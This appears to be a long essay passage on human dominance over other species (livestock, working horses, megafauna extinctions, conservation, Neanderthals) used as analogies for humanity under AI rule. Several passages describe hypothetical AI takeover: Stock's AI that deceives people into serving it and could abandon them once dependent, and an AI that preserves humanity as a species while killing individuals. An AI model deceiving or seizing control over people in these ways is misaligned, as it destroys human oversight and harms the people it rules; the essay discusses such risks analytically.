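*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, the mass of domesticated mammals rose by 400 per cent over the period, while that of wild mammals fell to about 60 million tonnes.

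The figures for wild mammals are the weakest. Critics using a different method estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls unreasonably high. The group's 2018 paper also compared today's mammals with Barnosky's 2008 estimate of the total weight of wild mammals before many large species died out in prehistory. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* questions that estimate. Even if the critics' 55 million tonnes were right, livestock would outweigh those 158 species by more than eleven to one.

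This mass gives cattle no power over their owners, and their numbers do not protect them, because people decide how many there are. Farmers keep 1.5 billion cattle because people buy beef, milk and leather, and farmers choose how many to breed and when each one dies. In 2001 the British authorities had more than six million cattle, sheep and pigs killed to stop an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Most adult animals recover from the disease, and the main purpose of the cull was to protect the farm trade.

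Animals have gained some legal protection. Since 2012 the European Union has banned the barren battery cage, and the cages it still allows must have a perch, a nest and some litter for pecking and scratching. Hens' behaviour helped to win this reform only because scientists studied it and voters cared about the results. Protection also depends more on people's affection for an animal than on the animal's need. Every American state treats serious cruelty to a dog as a felony, but the federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover chickens, by far the most numerous animals in American slaughterhouses. Pigs are probably about as intelligent as dogs, but people rarely live with them.

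### Animals that went wild again

Some domesticated animals have established feral populations, which live and breed without human care, so domestication does not always destroy the ability to survive alone. Dingoes descend from dogs that reached Australia at least 3,000 years ago, and *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that their brains are larger than those of domestic dogs of similar size. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar recovery. Not all feral animals recover in this way. Cucchi and colleagues found that, after some 200 years in the wild, Australia's feral pigs had brains 14 per cent smaller than those of wild boars, although the researchers had expected their brains to have grown larger again.

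Unlike dairy cows, feral animals choose their own food and mates, but people still decide how many may live and where. Australia maintains a fence about 5,600 kilometres long to keep dingoes away from sheep, and farmers shoot and poison those that get through. In October 2023 the government of New South Wales approved shooting feral horses from helicopters in Kosciuszko National Park, where it aimed to reduce the herd to 3,000.

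The American government is gentler. A 1971 law protects wild horses and burros on public land as symbols of the pioneer West. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages most of them, estimated in 2025 that there were about 73,000, nearly three times as many as it wants. It rounds up thousands in a typical year and keeps more than 60,000 in corrals and pastures. The horses owe this treatment to Americans who like them, and Congress could repeal the law.

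Feral pigs come closest to having standing. About six million live in the United States, where they dig up crops and where hunters, trappers and a federal control programme have failed to get rid of them. They survive because they breed quickly and hide well. But they defend only their existence, and only where killing them all would cost too much. On Santiago, an island in the Galápagos, conservation workers killed more than 18,000 feral pigs over about 30 years, and none were left by 2000.

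### The decline of the working horse

American horses show what can happen to a protected animal when people stop needing its work. Railways created more work for horses in the nineteenth century rather than replacing them, because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1900 and peaked at about 26 million in the second half of the 1910s.

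Cars and lorries then took over transport, and tractors took over ploughing. By 1960 about three million horses and mules remained, a fall of almost nine-tenths in roughly 45 years, though nobody had campaigned against them. Farmers bred fewer foals and sold many unneeded animals for slaughter. Some became Ken-L Ration, a canned dog food. Keeping a horse was expensive, since horses and mules had eaten the produce of roughly a quarter of American cropland. In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark observes that horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would no longer have paid for their feed.

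Laws against cruelty did not prevent the decline in horse numbers. New York had passed one in 1866, largely because the beating of carriage horses had shocked people, and other states had followed. These laws restricted what owners could do to a horse but did not require anyone to keep one. Horses' usefulness had protected their population until tractors became cheaper. The population has since recovered to between six and seven million because people enjoy riding and racing.

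The decline in horse numbers was probably less terrible for the horses than it appears from the figures. Much of it happened because fewer foals were born, which caused no suffering to the foals that never existed. Many of the horses that did live had easier lives than those that had pulled trams, though horses had no influence over either change.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human workers would lose their importance in production, as horses had when the tractor arrived. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in a 2015 essay, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, that people, unlike horses, can own property and so can live on the profits of the machines that replace them. People can also vote, and if necessary revolt, for a share of those profits.

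This is a good reply to Leontief, who was writing about machines in an economy that humans govern, but it is much weaker when applied to AI rule. Shares are worth something only if a court will enforce ownership, and votes matter only if the winner takes office. If AI systems decided what happened to humanity, they could cancel both shares and votes. Revolt would remain an option, one that horses never had, but its chances of success would depend on what people could still do without the machines.

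### Butler's forecast and Stock's

In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler, then running a sheep station in New Zealand, predicted that machines would eventually keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" in the Christchurch newspaper The Press. Writing less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, with humans doing the work of natural selection, and that people were creating their own successors.

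Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly. People treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep well on the whole, he wrote, and eating meat has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. Machines could not eat people, and they would need people to build, fuel and repair them. He admitted that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a long way off. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and said that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

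The letter is partly a joke, but its argument about kindness has a weakness that Butler himself had found. Kindness that rests on dependence lasts only as long as the dependence does. Horses lost that kindness within a century of his letter, when people stopped depending on them. In Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a fictional writer complains that many people seem ready to accept so "dishonourable" a future because they expect to be better off. That writer thinks comfort would not make up for the loss of rank.

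The biophysicist Gregory Stock offers a version for the age of data centres. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book, imagines an AI that decides to keep humans as servants and to convince them that it is serving them. It has them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, carry phones that record them and hand over control of their weapons. Stock's joke is that people are already doing all this, cheaply and with enthusiasm. He sees no reason for an AI to get rid of such useful creatures, and he doesn't himself believe in AI doomsday. (Some writers reverse the roles and say that humans are domesticating AI.)

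Stock also describes how an AI could dispose of humanity if it lost interest. It would spend a century helping people, while robots learned every human job and people came to rely on AI for food, transport and warmth. Then it would switch itself off. This second story undermines the first, because the robots that make the plan possible would also end the AI's need for servants, much as tractors ended the farmer's need for horses. The humans in the second story are domesticated without any breeding, because they have let others control their food for so long that they can't feed themselves.

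### Domestication as a bargain

Butler's remark about meat is an early form of the view that domestication benefits both humans and animals. Leslie Stephen, the Victorian critic, joked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. The fullest modern case is Stephen Budiansky's *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), which argues that some animals in effect chose domestication. Those that stayed near people found food and protection from predators, and left more descendants than those that kept away. Cattle, for example, are now found almost everywhere, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct.

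The idea that domestication began as a bargain is plausible for some species. Trut notes the long debate over whether wolves domesticated themselves by moving into a new niche around humans. Lord and colleagues treat domestication as adaptation to places that people have altered, whether or not anyone intended it. The idea of a bargain fits dogs best, since many still roam freely and live on human rubbish.

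Critics object that a bargain should benefit those who live under it. In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that the agricultural revolution made chickens and cattle successful as species but made individual chickens and cattle some of the most miserable animals that ever lived. An earlier critic, Henry Salt, rejected the idea that people do a pig a favour by breeding it for bacon, because a pig that never existed would not have missed anything. Some philosophers think a happy life is good for the one who lives it even if the alternative was never to exist, so Salt's point may not be decisive. But their view does not justify breeding animals whose lives are bad.

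Humans can also change the terms of domestication on their own. In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of breeds from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds 4.2. Breeding accounted for the difference, and many fast-growing birds now have trouble walking. If the junglefowl that first fed near people's rice fields made a bargain, it did not include these changes, and their descendants had no way to refuse them.

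## Endangered wildlife

Most large wild animals, unlike cattle, have never had an owner, but their numbers have long depended on people, in much of the world since well before farming began.

### The loss of the largest mammals

Fifty thousand years ago, South America had ground sloths as heavy as elephants, and Australia had *Diprotodon*, a plant-eating marsupial about the size of a rhinoceros. Of the 57 species of plant-eating mammal that then weighed a tonne or more, 11 survive.

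In a 2004 paper, Anthony Barnosky and colleagues counted the genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals over 44 kilograms that each continent had lost. The dates below are approximate, and archaeologists still argue about when people first reached Australia and the Americas.

| Continent | Arrival of modern humans (years ago) | Main period of losses (years ago) | Large mammal genera lost |
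|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50,000–65,000 | 50,000–40,000 | 88% |
| South America | at least 14,500 | 13,000–10,000 | 83% |
| North America | at least 15,000 | 13,000–11,000 | 72% |
| Eurasia | about 50,000 | 50,000–10,000 | 36% |
| Africa | evolved there | no clear peak | 18% |

These are shares of genera that died out, and it would take a separate argument to turn them into probabilities about AI.

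In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024), Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues point out that where no earlier member of the human lineage had lived, well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the time modern humans arrived. Losses were severe in those places and more moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where humans had been evolving for a long time. A common explanation is that African animals became wary as human hunters slowly improved, whereas Australian and American animals suddenly met skilled hunters. If so, how quickly a dominant party appears matters as well as how powerful it becomes.

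### Hunting or climate

The American palaeontologist Paul Martin started the modern debate in 1966 with his "overkill" hypothesis, according to Nautilus. He proposed that people spreading through North America had hunted its large mammals to extinction. The main rival explanation is that climate change at the end of the last ice age destroyed the animals' habitat.

In North America, hunting and climate change are hard to separate as explanations for the extinctions, because people spread across the continent at about the time the ice age ended. Archaeologists have also found convincing evidence of hunting for only a few of the genera that died out there. In the Arctic, DNA preserved in soil suggests that mammoths disappeared as wetter ground replaced the dry grassland they fed on.

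But the same kinds of animals had survived many earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. According to ScienceAlert, Svenning's team also found that losses were as heavy in places with a stable climate as in places without one. Ground sloths lived on in Cuba and Hispaniola for several thousand years after they had vanished from the American mainland, and disappeared only after people reached the islands. Warming at the end of the ice age can't easily explain that delay.

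Most researchers now accept that people contributed to the extinctions, but they disagree about how much. Svenning and colleagues think that hunting explains the pattern and that climate was not a substantial cause. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of how past climate changes affected life, still treats the question as open and notes that researchers have few direct dates for when each species died out. Barnosky's paper argues that human pressure and rapid climate change together did more damage than either would have alone.

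Recent studies have strengthened the case that hunting caused extinctions in some places and weakened it in others. In 2025 Luciano Prates and colleagues reported that now-extinct large mammals dominated people's diet in southern South America before 11,600 years ago. In the same year Michael Archer and colleagues re-examined a cut kangaroo bone from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia, long treated as evidence of butchery. They concluded that someone cut the bone after it had dried out, so it is not evidence that people hunted the animal. The human role in the extinctions seems well established overall, but there is little direct evidence from Australia, which lost the highest share of its large animals.

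### Why light hunting can destroy a slow-breeding species

Small bands with spears could hardly have massacred animals across a continent, but hunting could still have wiped out the very large ones because they breed slowly, as orangutans do. An African elephant usually has her first calf in her early teens, after a 22-month pregnancy, and waits four or five years before having the next.

Suppose a region has 1,000 large animals, and births exceed natural deaths by 3 per cent a year. If hunters kill 5 per cent of the animals each year, the population shrinks by 2 per cent a year instead of growing. After a year there are 980 animals, and no hunter would notice the difference. After 50 years there are about 364, after 100 years about 133, and after 230 years fewer than ten. Deer that could increase by 30 per cent a year would still increase by 25 per cent under the same hunting, until they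 ran short of food.

The example assumes that hunters kill fewer animals as the animals become scarce. If they instead kill 50 every year, the last one dies in the thirty-first year. Real hunters were probably somewhere between these two cases. A predator that eats only mammoths starves when mammoths run out, but people could live on deer, fish and plants and still kill any mammoth they came across.

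In 2001 John Alroy tested this reasoning with a computer simulation of people spreading through North America. He assumed that the human population grew slowly and that hunters took prey at random. The simulation, which included no change in climate, correctly predicted whether 32 of 41 prey species would survive. This shows that hunting could have been enough to cause the extinctions, though it doesn't prove that hunting was the actual cause.

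The simulated hunters could wipe out a species without wanting to or even knowing that it was in decline. The real hunters presumably didn't know either, since none of them could have counted the mammoths on a continent. So a group can lose its status and then die out without the dominant group making any decision about it.

### The Red List and the Living Planet Index

The IUCN's December 2026 Red List covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 are at risk of extinction, according to TSN's Ukrainian news report *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*. About 31,000 of those at risk are plants and fungi. The share at risk is 41 per cent for amphibians, 38 per cent for sharks and rays, 26 per cent for mammals and 11 per cent for birds.

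The number of species at risk on the IUCN Red List rises with almost every update, partly because biologists keep assessing more species. In October 2025, 48,646 of the 172,620 species on the list, or 28 per cent, were at risk, according to The Wildlife Society. The share was the same in December 2026. The trend for birds is more worrying. IUCN reported in its 2025 update that 61 per cent of bird species had declining populations, up from 44 per cent in 2016.

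The other widely quoted measure is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London manages with the conservation group WWF. The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. These populations declined by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022, or about 2.5 per cent a year, according to Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026). The average decline was 85 per cent for freshwater species, 69 per cent for land species and 59 per cent for marine species.

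This does not mean that 73 per cent of the world's wild animals have gone, although Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024) warns that people often misread or misreport the index. It averages proportional changes in populations, whatever their size. Imagine a region with 100,000 antelope and 1,000 rhinos. Over fifty years the antelope hold steady, so their final number is 1 times the original, while the rhinos fall to 73, or 0.073 times the original. The index uses a geometric mean, which for two populations is the square root of the two ratios multiplied together:

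√(1 × 0.073) ≈ 0.27

The average population is therefore 27 per cent of its original size, a decline of 73 per cent, but the region has lost only 927 of its 101,000 animals, less than 1 per cent. The real calculation averages in several stages and weights groups and regions differently, but it can also produce a large average decline when only a small share of all animals has been lost.

A few disastrous declines can therefore dominate the result. About half of the populations are stable or growing, according to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026). In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues removed the 2.4 per cent of populations with the most extreme declines from an earlier version of the index, and the average changed from a fall of more than half to a slight rise. The collapses are real, but they are concentrated in some populations, so the average is a poor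 guide to how a typical one has fared. The index also starts in 1970, so a species that people had nearly wiped out by then can count as a success for recovering a small part of what it lost.

### Whales after whaling

The humpback whale is among the species that have recovered furthest. Twentieth-century whalers killed about 250,000 humpbacks, most of them in the southern hemisphere. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, banned commercial hunting of humpbacks in stages between 1955 and 1966. Its general moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1985–86 season.

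The humpback whale population that breeds off Brazil fell from about 27,000 before commercial whaling to roughly 450 in the 1950s, then recovered to about 25,000 by 2019. The world total is probably around 135,000, and the IUCN lists the species as Least Concern, its category for species at low risk of extinction.

The early bans depended on governments that did not always keep their word. Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the southern hemisphere between 1947 and 1973 and declared fewer than 3,000. By the time of the moratorium, vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced whale oil in most uses, and too few large whales remained to support a big industry, so most countries that voted for it gave up very little. Norway, which still had an industry to protect, objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan resumed it in 2019 after leaving the commission. Goodwill clearly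 helped the humpback, but people have rarely had to give up a large profit to act on it.

Other whales have recovered less. The sei whale population has grown from around 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s to around 45,000, according to Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. But it may still be 50 to 70 per cent below its 1956 level. Ships still hit sei whales, and fishing gear still entangles them.

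Ending hunting also doesn't protect animals from the side effects of other human activity. The humpback population of the North Pacific fell by about 20 per cent between 2012 and 2021, probably because a marine heatwave reduced its food. Sealers had nearly exterminated the Antarctic fur seal by the early twentieth century, and its numbers recovered into the millions once they stopped. Since 2000, however, the population has halved because food has become scarcer, according to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026). Nobody has resumed hunting the seals, but emissions from power stations and cars on other continents contribute to the climate change that is reducing their food.

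### The green turtle

For centuries, people hunted green turtles for meat and collected their eggs, and fishing nets drowned many more. In October 2025 the IUCN moved the species from Endangered to Least Concern. Scripps News reports that this followed 50 years of work across about 80 countries where the turtles nest. People guarded nesting beaches and reduced artificial coastal lighting, which can lead hatchlings away from the sea. Fishing fleets adopted gear that lets turtles escape. The recovery has been strongest in the Mediterranean, Hawaii, Brazil and the Caribbean.

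Turtle protection is better evidence of restraint than humpback protection, because some of the people who had to change their behaviour were still making money from it. In the late 1980s the American government began to require shrimp trawlers to fit a metal grid that pushes turtles out of the net. Shrimpers complained that the grids also let shrimp escape, and in 1989 they blockaded ports on the Gulf coast, but the rule survived. However, most of the people who wanted the rule did not catch shrimp, so it did not reduce their income.

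The IUCN lists green turtles as Least Concern because their risk of extinction is low, but a species can be at low risk and still be far below its historical numbers. The Caribbean alone may have had tens of millions of green turtles before Europeans arrived, many more than it has now.

### Wolves in Europe

European governments spent centuries trying to wipe out wolves by paying bounties, organising hunts and distributing poison. By the early twentieth century, they had eliminated them from most of western Europe. This was deliberate, unlike the decline of most endangered species. Wolves hunt in coordinated packs and are good at avoiding people, but these skills did not protect them from farmers with guns and strychnine.

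Wolves survived in places such as Italy's Apennines, north-west Spain, the Balkans and the Carpathians. The Bern Convention, a 1979 treaty on European wildlife, listed the wolf as strictly protected, and the European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 did the same for most of the EU's wolves. People also left many upland farms, and deer and wild boar multiplied. Wolves spread mostly without conservationists having to breed or release them. They walked from Italy into France and from Poland into Germany, where a pair raised the country's first pack in modern times in 2000. By 2022 Europe had at least 21,500 wolves, 58 per cent more than a decade earlier.

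Wolves needed less human help to recover than mountain gorillas, which have needed guards and vets. Wolves mainly needed people to stop killing them. But wolves in the EU kill about 56,000 domestic animals a year, most of them sheep and goats, and governments pay about €17 million a year in compensation. The animals killed are only about 0.02 per cent of the EU's livestock, but the loss can be severe for a farmer who loses twenty sheep in a night.

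As wolves spread, farmers and hunters lobbied governments to weaken the law. In September 2022 a wolf killed Dolly, a pony belonging to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A year later von der Leyen said that wolf packs had become a danger to livestock in some regions, and in December 2023 the Commission proposed to reduce the wolf's protection. The members of the Bern Convention voted in December 2024 to move the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected", a change that took effect in March 2025. In May the European Parliament voted 371 to 162 for the matching change to EU law, which came into force in July.

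EU governments may now allow wolf hunting more freely or keep stricter rules, but they must still keep the species in what the directive calls "favourable conservation status". The EU used ordinary votes to reduce protection that its own institutions had created, and the process took about eighteen months.

The wolves were behaving as they always had, but in more places, and the people who wanted weaker protection cited the recovery itself as a reason. Protection had been easy to support when there were few wolves and they lived far from most voters. A dominant party may generally find it easiest to tolerate a weaker one that stays small. If so, the dominant party's goodwill would be least reliable when the weaker group was recovering, which is when that group would most need it.

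### Recovery or better treatment

These cases show that a dominant species can come to value a weaker one and restrain itself despite some losses. That matters because a pessimist about AI rule might assume that the powerful never give anything up. Farmers in Europe put up with wolves that kill their sheep, though many do so unwillingly. India's government protects tigers even though they kill dozens of people there in a typical year. The number of wild tigers worldwide rose from about 3,200 in 2010 to roughly 5,700 in 2025, according to Scripps News.

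People can also reverse an extreme loss. Hunting had eliminated the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, from the wild by the 1970s, but zoos and governments bred captive animals and released them. Down To Earth reports that more than 1,200 mature oryx now live in the wild. This wild population would probably not exist if people had lost interest in 1975.

Humans show little restraint compared with the damage they do. According to the Living Planet Report, about $7.3 trillion went into activities that harm nature in 2023, roughly 33 times the $220 billion that went into protecting or restoring it. People who value wildlife usually also value cheap food and fuel, and for most species that second preference has had more effect.

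Conquered peoples have sometimes regained standing by winning allies among their rulers, and whales can seem to have done the same. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, a record of whale song that helped turn public opinion against whaling.

But the whales were not addressing people, and like freed apes they gained nothing they could use to defend themselves. A colonised people may have an army or a parliament by the time its allies lose interest, while humpbacks have only grown in number. A population of 135,000 is no better able to stop a whaling fleet than a population of 10,000 was, and ships and harpoons have improved. The recovery counts only as better treatment because it would not survive if people stopped caring or found a new profit in whales. The same is true of the recoveries of the turtle and the wolf.

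Decades of good treatment do not guarantee security. The wolf's protection was more than four decades old when governments reduced it. The whaling moratorium has also lasted for four decades, and it is reasonable to hope that humpbacks will stay protected. Few people today want to hunt them, and laws, habits and moral views may make their protection hard to remove, even if nothing the whales do keeps it in place. Some wild species thrive without any human goodwill, but large, slow-breeding animals are rarely among them.

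Humans under AI rule would also have reason to ask whether the AI's restraint protected individuals or only the species. Conservation mostly protects species, and it allows people to kill individual animals as long as enough remain. Green turtles are now a success by that standard, although most of the original population is gone. An AI system that valued humanity in the same way could keep a few million healthy people, enough to avoid any danger of extinction, and shoot some of them when they became a nuisance.

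## Neanderthals and other extinct humans

Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of living people. They made complex stone tools, used fire and hunted large animals in groups. When *Homo sapiens*, the species of all living people, spread into Europe, both species wanted the same game and shelter. The case therefore falls between human power over animals, where the gap in ability is enormous, and the conquest of one people by another, where there is little or no inborn gap. The Neanderthals disappeared, but nobody has established that a difference in intelligence was the reason.

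### The last Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. A few may have survived longer in southern Spain, perhaps until 37,000 years ago, according to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*

Most Neanderthal lineages in Europe died out well before the Neanderthals themselves did. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026), Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues compared mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, from 59 Neanderthals. Europe had several maternal lineages until about 65,000 years ago, during a harsh glacial period. After that, nearly all Neanderthals from Spain to the Caucasus belonged to a single lineage, which probably spread from south-western France. Their numbers seem to have fallen sharply again from about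 44,500 years ago, reaching a low about 42,000 years ago. The evidence for this second decline is limited because mitochondrial DNA records only one line of descent.

*Homo sapiens* reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago and shared it with Neanderthals for at least 5,000 years, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024). The two species may not have lived side by side. *Homo sapiens* were in central Germany long before the last Neanderthals of south-western Europe died, but dates from bone tools in Belgium suggest that the two species never overlapped there.

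Modern humans and Neanderthals certainly met somewhere, because people whose ancestors left Africa have 2 to 3 per cent Neanderthal ancestry. Sümer and colleagues date this interbreeding to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a study of the same period in Spain and Portugal, also cites a wider estimate of 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. The two species had probably also interbred in at least two much earlier periods, the first more than 200,000 years ago.

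### Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*

Scientists identified the Denisovans in 2010, from DNA in a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in Siberia. Denisovans were more closely related to Neanderthals than to sapiens, and they passed some of their DNA to the ancestors of people who now live in Oceania. In 2025 researchers in China used proteins and DNA to link a nearly complete skull from Harbin to the Denisovans. Researchers still have so few Denisovan fossils that nobody knows when or why the last Denisovans died.

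*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. It stood a little over a metre tall and had a brain about a third the size of a living person's. Its youngest known bones are about 60,000 years old, and the youngest tools that archaeologists attribute to it are about 50,000 years old. Sapiens were spreading through the region around that time, but there is no direct evidence that they met *Homo floresiensis*.

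### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Most researchers think several causes combined to drive the Neanderthals extinct, but they disagree about which mattered most. Competition is the explanation closest to the second species argument. When two species depend on the same limited food, a slight advantage can let one displace the other. Suppose, for illustration, that sapiens and Neanderthals start equal in number and sapiens leave 2 per cent more descendants in each generation. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, there are 52 sapiens for every Neanderthal.

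*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and Homo sapiens exploited similar niches. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues, 2023) found that the two species coexisted longest where prey was plentiful, as expected if they competed for food. But in regions with less prey, Neanderthals sometimes disappeared before sapiens arrived, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

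In November 2026 Marco Vidal-Cordasco and two colleagues published *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, a study based on 15,520 computer simulations of Europe with different climates and numbers of sapiens. Changes in climate alone often emptied regions of Neanderthals but caused complete extinction in fewer than 2 per cent of runs, according to Discover's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction*. Extinction became much more likely when sapiens spread in large numbers. Sapiens occupied land that Neanderthals had abandoned in bad periods, so the Neanderthals could not return when conditions improved.

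*La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026), an Infobae article, describes a model which suggests that sapiens could live at densities about 25 per cent higher than Neanderthals. But in the model, the arrival of sapiens raised the risk of Neanderthal extinction "without requiring a selective advantage". The model's extinction percentages are shares of simulated runs, which depend on the scenarios the modellers chose, and are not the odds that real Neanderthals faced.

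Isolated groups did worst in these simulations. A band of 30 people that loses several hunters in one winter can recover if it has neighbours to join or marry. Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, mapped the regions that could have supported stable populations of each species. *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?* (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026) reports that the sapiens regions were better connected. Larger networks may also have helped sapiens preserve and build on inventions. Such networks could reflect better language or planning, but they could equally reflect geography or a larger initial population.

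Small, inbred populations are another possible cause of extinction, even without rivals. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019), by Krist Vaesen and colleagues, modelled Neanderthals as equal to sapiens in every way. It found that inbreeding, bad luck and Allee effects (falls in breeding success when a population becomes sparse, for example because mates are hard to find) could together have been enough to cause extinction.

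DNA from the Altai Mountains in Siberia fits this account, since Neanderthals there lived in small groups and some had closely related parents. But *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France, most of whom lived within a few thousand years of the Neanderthals' extinction, and found no sign of mating between close relatives. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out", as Day (2026) reports in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*. Low diversity could still have left Neanderthals vulnerable even if diversity was not declining, and Cosimo Posth, who led the mitochondrial study, thinks it may have.

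Some early sapiens also lived in small populations. Sümer and colleagues analysed the genomes of people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. These people belonged to a single population of perhaps 300, with about as much inbreeding as a Neanderthal from Croatia. Whatever abilities they had as sapiens, they left no detectable descendants among later people.

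Climate alone is a weak explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction, because they had lived through several earlier glacial periods. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues found in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) that the territory suitable for Neanderthals did not shrink as their numbers fell, although the model stops some 10,000 years before they disappeared. But Fotiadou and colleagues found that the range of suitable conditions generally narrowed after about 130,000 years ago, with low points about 65,000 years ago and around the time of the extinction. Cold could still have killed populations that were already fragile, as the study of Spain and Portugal suggests.

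Finally, sapiens may have absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) assumes that the Neanderthal communities totalled a few thousand people, that the sapiens population was ten to a hundred times as large, and that small groups of sapiens repeatedly joined the Neanderthals. Under these assumptions, the Neanderthal share of the mixed population's ancestry would fall almost to zero over many generations.

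The DNA found so far does not support this for north-western Europe. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that usable nuclear DNA is available for 16 Neanderthals from the last 10,000 years or so before the species died out, and none had a recent sapiens ancestor. All 13 sapiens of similar age from Europe and Asia had Neanderthal ancestry. Mixed children may have grown up mainly among sapiens, in which case Neanderthal communities would have lost potential parents without gaining any. But several of the early sapiens groups with recent Neanderthal ancestors also died out or left few descendants, so much of that later interbreeding had little effect on people alive today.

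### Replacement without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether sapiens needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. They simulated bands of sapiens in one region, Africa, and bands of Neanderthals in another, Europe and the Levant. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band takes its place. The replacement usually comes from the same region, but occasionally it is a sapiens band that has just arrived from Africa. The two species don't interbreed, and neither is better at surviving.

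Something similar happens to surnames in a remote village. Some die out in every generation because a family happens to have no children who pass the name on. If newcomers arrive from a city every few years and nobody from the village moves to the city, all the old surnames will eventually disappear, even if they never put the people who had them at a disadvantage.

Suppose Europe has room for *N* bands. When a sapiens band settles there, its descendants have about a 1/*N* chance of eventually filling the continent. With 500 bands that is 0.2 per cent, so almost every colony fails. But others follow from Africa, whereas Neanderthals cannot return once their last band has gone. Replacement is therefore certain if migration continues for long enough, however rare it is. The time it takes grows roughly with the square of *N*.

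Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa, although there is no archaeological evidence that they did. Either species could then replace the other. When bands from both regions were equally likely to migrate, the odds depended on the sizes of the two populations:

odds that sapiens replace Neanderthals ≈ (bands in Africa ÷ bands in Europe)²

With three times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, the odds are about 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent probability, so an initial difference in numbers matters more than one might expect.

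The model also has to fit the time that replacement took. Kolodny and Feldman assumed an overlap of 12,000 years and a European population of 5,000 people in bands of 50. On those figures, they would reject chance as an explanation only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years, a rate they consider very slow. If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, the threshold would be about once every 200 years, which is a stricter condition but not an absurd one.

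Kolodny and Feldman's model does not show that chance was the cause. They think the two species probably did differ in ways that affected survival, and that each may have had some advantages. They offer the model as a null hypothesis, an explanation that others should rule out before they claim a special advantage for sapiens. In the version with one-way migration, Neanderthals disappear whether or not sapiens are superior, and even a modest Neanderthal advantage would probably not have saved them. Their disappearance therefore cannot be evidence that sapiens were superior.

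The model's weakness is that it assumes the migration without explaining it. If sapiens left Africa repeatedly because they were better at crossing deserts or planning journeys, then ability did matter, but by increasing the number of migrants rather than by deciding contests in Europe. Vaesen and colleagues object to a different assumption, that the two species competed for the same habitats.

Claims that sapiens were superior therefore need evidence other than their survival. The usual evidence is the richer art and more varied tools that appeared in Europe around the time sapiens replaced Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman reply that contact between the two species may have caused these innovations by exposing each to new rivals and new ideas. In the Levant, where both species had lived for much longer, their tools from before the replacement are indistinguishable.

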